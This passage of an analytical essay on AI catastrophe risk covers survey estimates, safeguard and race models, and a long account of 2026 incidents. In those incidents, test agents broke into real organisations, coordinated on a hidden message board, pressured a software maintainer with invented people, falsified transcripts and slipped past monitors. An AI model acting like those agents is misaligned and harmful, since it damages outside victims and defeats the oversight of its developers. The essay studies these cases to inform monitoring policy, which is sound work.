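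The estimates also depend on who answers. Nine in ten people invited in 2024 did not reply, and the sample probably has too few staff of frontier developers, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read an earlier questionnaire and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. When people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard were asked nearly the same question beforehand, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, which shows how much selection can affect the results.

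Adding similar respondents would not remove these doubts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their agreement with the human median adds little evidence, because the models learned from human-written text, probably including reports of these surveys.

Researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster do not show what they want done, either. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so comparing the two results is a poor way to measure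 how much opinion has changed.

### Dates for advanced AI

Press reports often mix these probabilities with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. AI Impacts asks separately for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. An earlier date leaves less time to set up monitoring, but it does not by itself make a bad outcome more likely.

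The dates are more useful as a test of how reliable the answers are. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The two conditions differ, but it is hard to see why they would be met half a century apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of 69 years in the 2023 round and counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. A change of wording that can shift a date by decades could also shift a probability estimate by several percentage points.

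### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts by experts with those by superforecasters, people who have predicted events accurately over short periods. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for disasters from any cause by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' about 2%. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and of extinction caused by AI by then at 0.0001%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

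The institute then brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. Answering one of the most important short-term questions they identified would close only about one point of the twenty-point gap. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger comes, which matters a great deal to someone deciding what to fund this year.

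More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its standing panel of experts, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. An overall estimate would also need the probability of each scenario.

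Experts give much higher figures for smaller disasters. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill fifty people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which for the experts implies a chance of roughly 15% by that date.

This is hard to reconcile with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance each of causing, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would exceed 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, and some, such as unemployment, can cost $100 billion without any single event. Even so,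 expert panels asked less than a year apart seem to expect very different things over the next few years.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an estimate from steps. The three philosophers start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, by which they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They then look for ways the argument could fail:

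- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. One of their examples is a person who trusts mainly in alignment and gives the four a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, in the order above. Then

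P(destruction) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Small disagreements grow quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the four a 90% chance gets a 1 in 10,000 probability of destruction, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. Cappelen and colleagues say the optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival differ by a factor of less than three.

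The philosophers conclude that the danger is at least 5% unless one is very confident about survival. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the danger at 5% or less, there must then be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds if the plateaus fail. Two safeguards with a 50% chance each provide this. If each of the four safeguards has a 70% chance, the danger falls below 1%. A low estimate can therefore rest on great confidence in one safeguard or on moderate confidence in several, provided that the failure of one does not lower the others' chances.

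Multiplying each safeguard's chance of failure gives the correct chance that all of them fail, even when the failures depend on each other, as long as each number takes the earlier failures into account. That condition is doubtful, because it is easy to use the chance a safeguard would have on its own. Suppose catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each safeguard works 90% of the time, or a hard one, where each works 10% of the time. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, and multiplying those four chances gives a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. The true risk is about 33%, the average of 0.01% if the problem is easy and 65.61% if it is hard. It is higher because the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard, which lowers the second safeguard's chance of success from 50% to 18%.

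Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges facing the four safeguards as "structurally independent", but they concede that those facing alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with people is harder to control. A race also makes several safeguards more likely to fail together. They argue that it makes a ban hard to agree on, and it would also leave developers less time for work on alignment and oversight. If the race continues, low estimates reached by multiplying the four safeguards' probabilities of failure as if they were independent may therefore be too low.

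Dependence can also help humanity, because a serious accident might persuade governments to impose a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that saves a city in 2030. As a result, nobody is alarmed enough to stop the research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden drawback. Evaluators might reduce this drawback by publishing near misses, if officials take a near miss as seriously as the loss of a city.

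Their estimate covers a few thousand years, so it must be converted to a yearly risk before it can be compared with a yearly threshold. A 5% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 1 in 58,000 a year, which is too low to justify even the cheap monitoring scheme. If the whole risk falls within one century, it is about 1 in 2,000 a year during that century.

### Whether the numbers may guide policy

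Some experts decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, some respondents called it low, and others thought too little is known to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade a reasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

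Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A fire insurer can estimate risk by counting houses that burned down, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases to count, and no theory of AI is good enough to calculate the risk without them. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and they have no record of accuracy on events this rare.

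It is hard to build a track record on forecasts of unlikely disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If the first forecaster is right, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, so that result would be only weak evidence against her. It would take about 300 such questions without a disaster to cast serious doubt on her estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, so their lower estimates for 2100 are not automatically more reliable than the experts'.

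Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published in the online journal Lawfare. He points out that governments act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He also argues that the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the whole does not. Machines already outperform people in chess and many other narrow fields, an AI told to sort data quickly deleted it all, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction. One can estimate the probability of each part and multiply them to estimate the probability of the whole.

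Tokson is right that a government does not need an exact figure before it acts, but his proposed substitutes for one are less convincing. Maximin ignores probability once a risk counts as nontrivial, but deciding whether a risk is nontrivial still depends on the disputed probabilities. It also gives little guidance when restraint could end terribly too. The precedents show that each step is conceivable, but not how likely it is, and the steps' probabilities can't simply be multiplied because the steps depend on one another. Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the danger at 10% or more, but in the 2023 survey, the share who did so ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

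### Setting the estimates against the thresholds

In the worked example on decision theory, a $1 billion monitoring scheme was worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 34,000, and a $1 trillion halt was worthwhile if it was above 1 in 1,700. Those figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills one person in ten, the loss is a tenth as large, so the thresholds rise to 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 170. The table converts five estimates to yearly rates by spreading each evenly over the period it covers. It counts permanent disempowerment as a loss equal to extinction.

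| Estimate | Rate per year | Monitoring | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: 10%, read as a chance over 100 years | 1 in 950 | yes | yes |
| Worried group: 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | yes | yes |
| Sceptical group: 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | no | no |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: 10% by 2100, one in ten people killed | 1 in 710 | yes | no |
| LEAP experts, slow progress: 2% by 2100, one in ten people killed | 1 in 3,700 | narrowly no | no |

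Some of the estimates are too low to justify even cheap monitoring, but some of these may understate the relevant risk. The threshold rule uses the chance of disaster without monitoring, whereas forecasters try to predict what will actually happen, including how people respond. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates partly assume that somebody will be watching and will act, so they are a poor argument against paying for monitoring.

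A government also doesn't have to decide which group is right. It can average their estimates, weighting each by how much it trusts the group. If it gives the worried group a 1% chance of being right and the sceptics 99%, the danger by 2100 is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.12% ≈ 0.32%,

or about 1 in 24,000 a year, enough for the monitoring scheme. If the scheme also has a 5% yearly chance of setting off a needless $100 billion halt, the worried group needs a weight of about 6%. A deliberate halt needs about 22%.

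Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against a halt than against monitoring. A government has no record of accuracy with which to decide whether the worried group deserves a weight of 10% or 30%, and the case for a halt depends on the answer. Without such a record, it is also hard to justify a weight below 1%, but a government would need a weight that low to reject the cheap monitoring scheme if the scheme really prevents one disaster in a hundred and rarely raises a costly false alarm.

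## Tests and incidents in which AI systems left their bounds

Tests and incidents show what AI systems have done, so they might persuade people whom no survey would. If evidence is several times likelier when a danger is real than when it is not, it raises a low estimate of that danger by about the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 64,000 a year, and the $1 billion monitoring scheme needed a chance of 1 in 34,000 to be justified. Evidence about twice as likely if the danger is real would raise the sceptics' estimate past that threshold.

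The factor depends on what the sceptic expected beforehand. A sceptic who thought AI agents would never break into strangers' computers unasked has much more to revise after July 2026 than one who expected a few break-ins on the way to a safe technology.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself onto machines outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench to measure the skills this would take. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.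 Models were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access.

If a system had to complete 11 steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 0.4% of the time (0.6^11), so a 60% score on the separate steps does not imply a 60% chance of completing them all. The true figure could be higher, because a system can retry a failed step, or lower, because the 60% is an average that includes steps it almost never completes. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and a real attempt would have to go undetected throughout. AISI thought success in real conditions was unlikely.

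AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support the inference that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself. Low scores were therefore reassuring. Higher scores remove that reassurance, but they don't prove that a model could replicate.

AISI had assigned the models these tasks and had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, which would have made the scores too low. It found none, but acknowledged that its monitors might miss such signs. The results should therefore raise estimates of what AI systems can do, but they are weak evidence of what systems will do unasked. The evidence on that comes mostly from 2026.

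### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, in which each agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

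AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The agents count as escaping AI only because they acted outside their task, since they had nothing to break out of. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even with all the necessary instructions.

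These conditions make the results a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see. But developers and testing bodies often run models without filters to measure their full abilities, so the results better reflect what happens inside those organizations. Monitoring only released products would miss these runs and cover only the settings where safeguards are strongest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

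OpenAI's agents also broke out during a test without the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of their main victim, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data from those systems.

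Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks with no legitimate solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

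The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that they were searching for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think their main purpose was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings, but had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would reject a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although some had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

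Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. One stopped because its instructions did not cover a real outside company, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information and set the scope of their work, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's response. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but OpenAI is the main source on how it handled the danger.

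By that account, the first message on the board dates from 12 May, during a training run. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. OpenAI reports that on 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

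OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. In the threshold rule, q was fairly high, since staff and alarms caught the early signs, but a was low. More alarms would not have helped much if the people receiving them had again let the run continue.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the intruders only on 20 July, after a new alert about its own systems.

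### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left a connection open.

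Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen systems ran the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The earliest incidents date from April. By the time Anthropic published its account of the incidents, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

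The review also missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The case is modest evidence that outside scrutiny is useful, because the company found it only while preparing for an outside investigation.

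### How long discovery took

The table covers cases disclosed between July and September 2026. AISI published its report on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. The first row covers a smaller incident from OpenAI's technical report, in which agents used Hugging Face login credentials during training in May that their owners had accidentally left public.

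| Case | Date of event | Developer learned | Disclosure | Who noticed first | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use of strangers' credentials | 13 and 26 May | unknown | by 26 August | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Anthropic: three organisations | earliest in April, other dates unknown | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
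| Anthropic: fourth case | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | 9 September | Anthropic | 182 to 242 days |
| AISI: actions during its exercise | 25–28 July | AISI: 28 July; Anthropic and OpenAI: unknown | 4 August | AISI's security staff; a project maintainer separately | up to 3 days for AISI |

The nine-day lag for Hugging Face is a generous count because it starts at the first break-in there and ends on the day OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents. The lag is 55 days if counted from 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through the software service. Some staff knew part of the story much earlier, but a detection lag ends only when somebody able to respond learns of the event.

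Even nine days is long compared with the attack, in which the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control in several groups of machines. AISI responded much faster, ending all the runs within an hour of its alarm. But nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, and the alarm came from general network security, which caught suspicious traffic after the fact.

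OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had not applied such monitoring to these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since refined its monitoring with knowledge of this attack, and an alert in June had already failed to stop a run. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

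The lags in the table probably understate how long such events stay hidden, because the table includes only cases that someone has found. It also leaves out dozens more incidents that METR documented across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder.

### Why a count gives no rate

Dozens of incidents could reflect a high or low rate of misbehavior, depending on how many times companies ran the AI systems. More incidents in 2026 than in 2025 could mean that agents became less reliable, that companies used them more, or that companies searched more thoroughly. For example, Anthropic found its first three cases because OpenAI's news prompted it to look.

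The total number of runs is useful only if the runs gave the system similar chances to misbehave. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or 1 in 23,500. Its second search found seven in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic had added many transcripts from other kinds of work. Both totals include runs other than the hacking exercises in which a connection was actually open. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

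Agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's exercise (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 15%. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

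The same problem is much larger in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were between 1% and 6% of the total. Most of them joined after finding the board, which other agents had started. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 separate failures would be misleading, but so would counting them as one failure, since each could have refused.

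The number of serious events in a year matters more for the threshold rule than the rate per run. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can cut agents' tendency to compromise computer systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But as with the aviation benchmark, a tiny rate per task can still mean many break-ins a year, and p depends on how many of those could lead to something worse.

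### Faulty tests or warnings

Anthropic at first described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had told the models to attack, given them no limits on where to look and wrongly told them that they were offline. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent that had attacked his company "wasn't trying to break things". If the test set-ups were to blame, developers can fix them, and the incidents give little reason to worry about ordinary use.

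By September Anthropic had partly changed its mind. It had changed the evidence the models saw and rerun them from various points in their transcripts. If the models had attacked because they wrongly believed they were in a simulation, clearer signs of a real target should have stopped them. Anthropic reports that these signs made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company, attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

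Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: they tend to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task, and they pursue the task recklessly. It says it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said they were. It also found that the first fault had become less common in newer models. In the simulated version of the case, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show how they would treat real targets.

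OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". Its strongest evidence comes from a training run that contributed to the research model, during which agents increasingly searched for hidden files, tested the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. OpenAI says the training then reinforced the search for such shortcuts, which may have made the model more likely to use them in July. The problem may therefore have gone beyond one badly sealed test.

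The faulty set-ups explain how the agents reached the internet better than they explain what the agents did there. The incidents support monitoring whether the models or the set-ups were at fault. Somebody needs to detect any fault in the models before they get more freedom, and somebody needed to check the set-ups, in which Anthropic and its partner overlooked an open connection for months.

### From crossing a limit to lasting independence

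None of these systems has been shown to survive an attempt to stop it. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end their runs. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the research model's whole family of models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test environment, coordinated with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its task.

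On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Ending a run therefore doesn't undo everything the run has done. This leftover material was the closest the agents came to independence, but it is much less than an AI system that keeps itself running on machines its developer cannot reach.

None of these systems designed or trained a better successor, so the incidents are not evidence of runaway self-improvement. Training did carry some behaviour forward, however. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. People ran that training, but the case shows how an unnoticed lapse can influence a model's later behaviour.

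How much a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises depends on which step towards it she had considered unlikely. Suppose her estimate was 1 in 64,000 a year, and she thought AI systems would first have to attack outsiders without being told to. That step has now happened. If she had given it a 25% chance, and her view of the later steps is unchanged, her estimate rises fourfold to 1 in 16,000, enough to justify the cheap monitoring scheme. If she had given it a 90% chance, her estimate barely moves and remains too low to justify the scheme. Her estimate would reach 1 in 1,700, the threshold for a halt, only if she had given the step less than a 3% chance. The pauses and stricter controls that followed the incidents may also have lowered the danger, which would be a reason to raise the estimate by less.

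The incidents are weaker evidence for the claim about racing. Haste is one possible explanation for letting a suspicious run continue in June and restarting tests three days after an outage in July, but OpenAI points to weaknesses in how its staff passed on and responded to warnings. Organisations can also neglect checks without a race. AISI sells no models and has no commercial rivals, yet it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models grew more capable. To find out whether a race makes organisations neglect more checks, researchers would need to compare developers under more and less competition, and these cases do not provide that comparison.

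## Models of a race: why competitors check less

Researchers can use a mathematical model to make the comparison that the incidents do not provide. They change the number of rivals or the size of the prize, hold everything else fixed, and calculate how much safety each developer gives up. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. A model that assumes skipping safety work saves time cannot show that it does, but it can show how large the effect on safety would be if it does, and which changes would help.

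### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (published in a journal in 2016), presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions hold a team back, and a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping them. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

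The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities often differ by several. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats any rival that keeps them all.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The examples below have two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

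Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If both teams are completely safe, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, an expected loss of ε/2. This cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. For n teams the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

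If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose if it is careful. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so it has little to lose by taking risks. A team with capability x chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins, and a team with a capability of 2 accepts none. The stronger team always wins, so the danger comes mostly from races in which both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 33%.

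When the teams know each other's capabilities too, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. If it were any safer, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore accepts a 90% risk of disaster, and the average risk is 42%.

### Why knowing more raises the risk

If two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, the leader expects to win and accepts a 5% risk. If both know how close they are, the leader accepts a 90% risk. When one team is far ahead, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, knowing each other's capabilities instead lowers the risk from 50% to 10%. But near ties are common enough in this example that sharing this information raises the average risk.

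The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safer when enmity is lower and skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but makes it safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning their rivals' as well can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is low.

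Frontier developers can test each other's products, though not unreleased models, so they probably come closest to knowing everyone's capability. An evaluator who told every developer how close its rivals were could therefore make the race more dangerous. This is not a reason to oppose an evaluator who reports to a government, or one who reports on precautions but not capability. In the model, teams also choose their level of safety only once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, and in models where rivals observe each other over time, hidden progress can make restraint harder to sustain.

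### Labs that give up time

Developers can also add to the danger by going too fast for safety research to keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models this kind of race. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose, once, what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

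The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given ability, k × speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends more months at that level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

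If the labs chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, delay would hurt them only by postponing their profits, which the model discounts at 0.25% a month. They would keep slowing down until another month of delay cut the cumulative hazard by no more than 0.0025.

A racing lab demands much more before it accepts a month's delay. A catastrophe at one lab destroys all three businesses, but each lab counts only the loss of its own. This is the hazard externality, the danger a lab adds without bearing it in full. There is also a contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. For N labs, the reduction in hazard that each demands is

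N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825,

where r is the discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's lead shifts the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. At this κ, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing lab thus turns down delays that would do up to 33 times as much good as the labs together would require.

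| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
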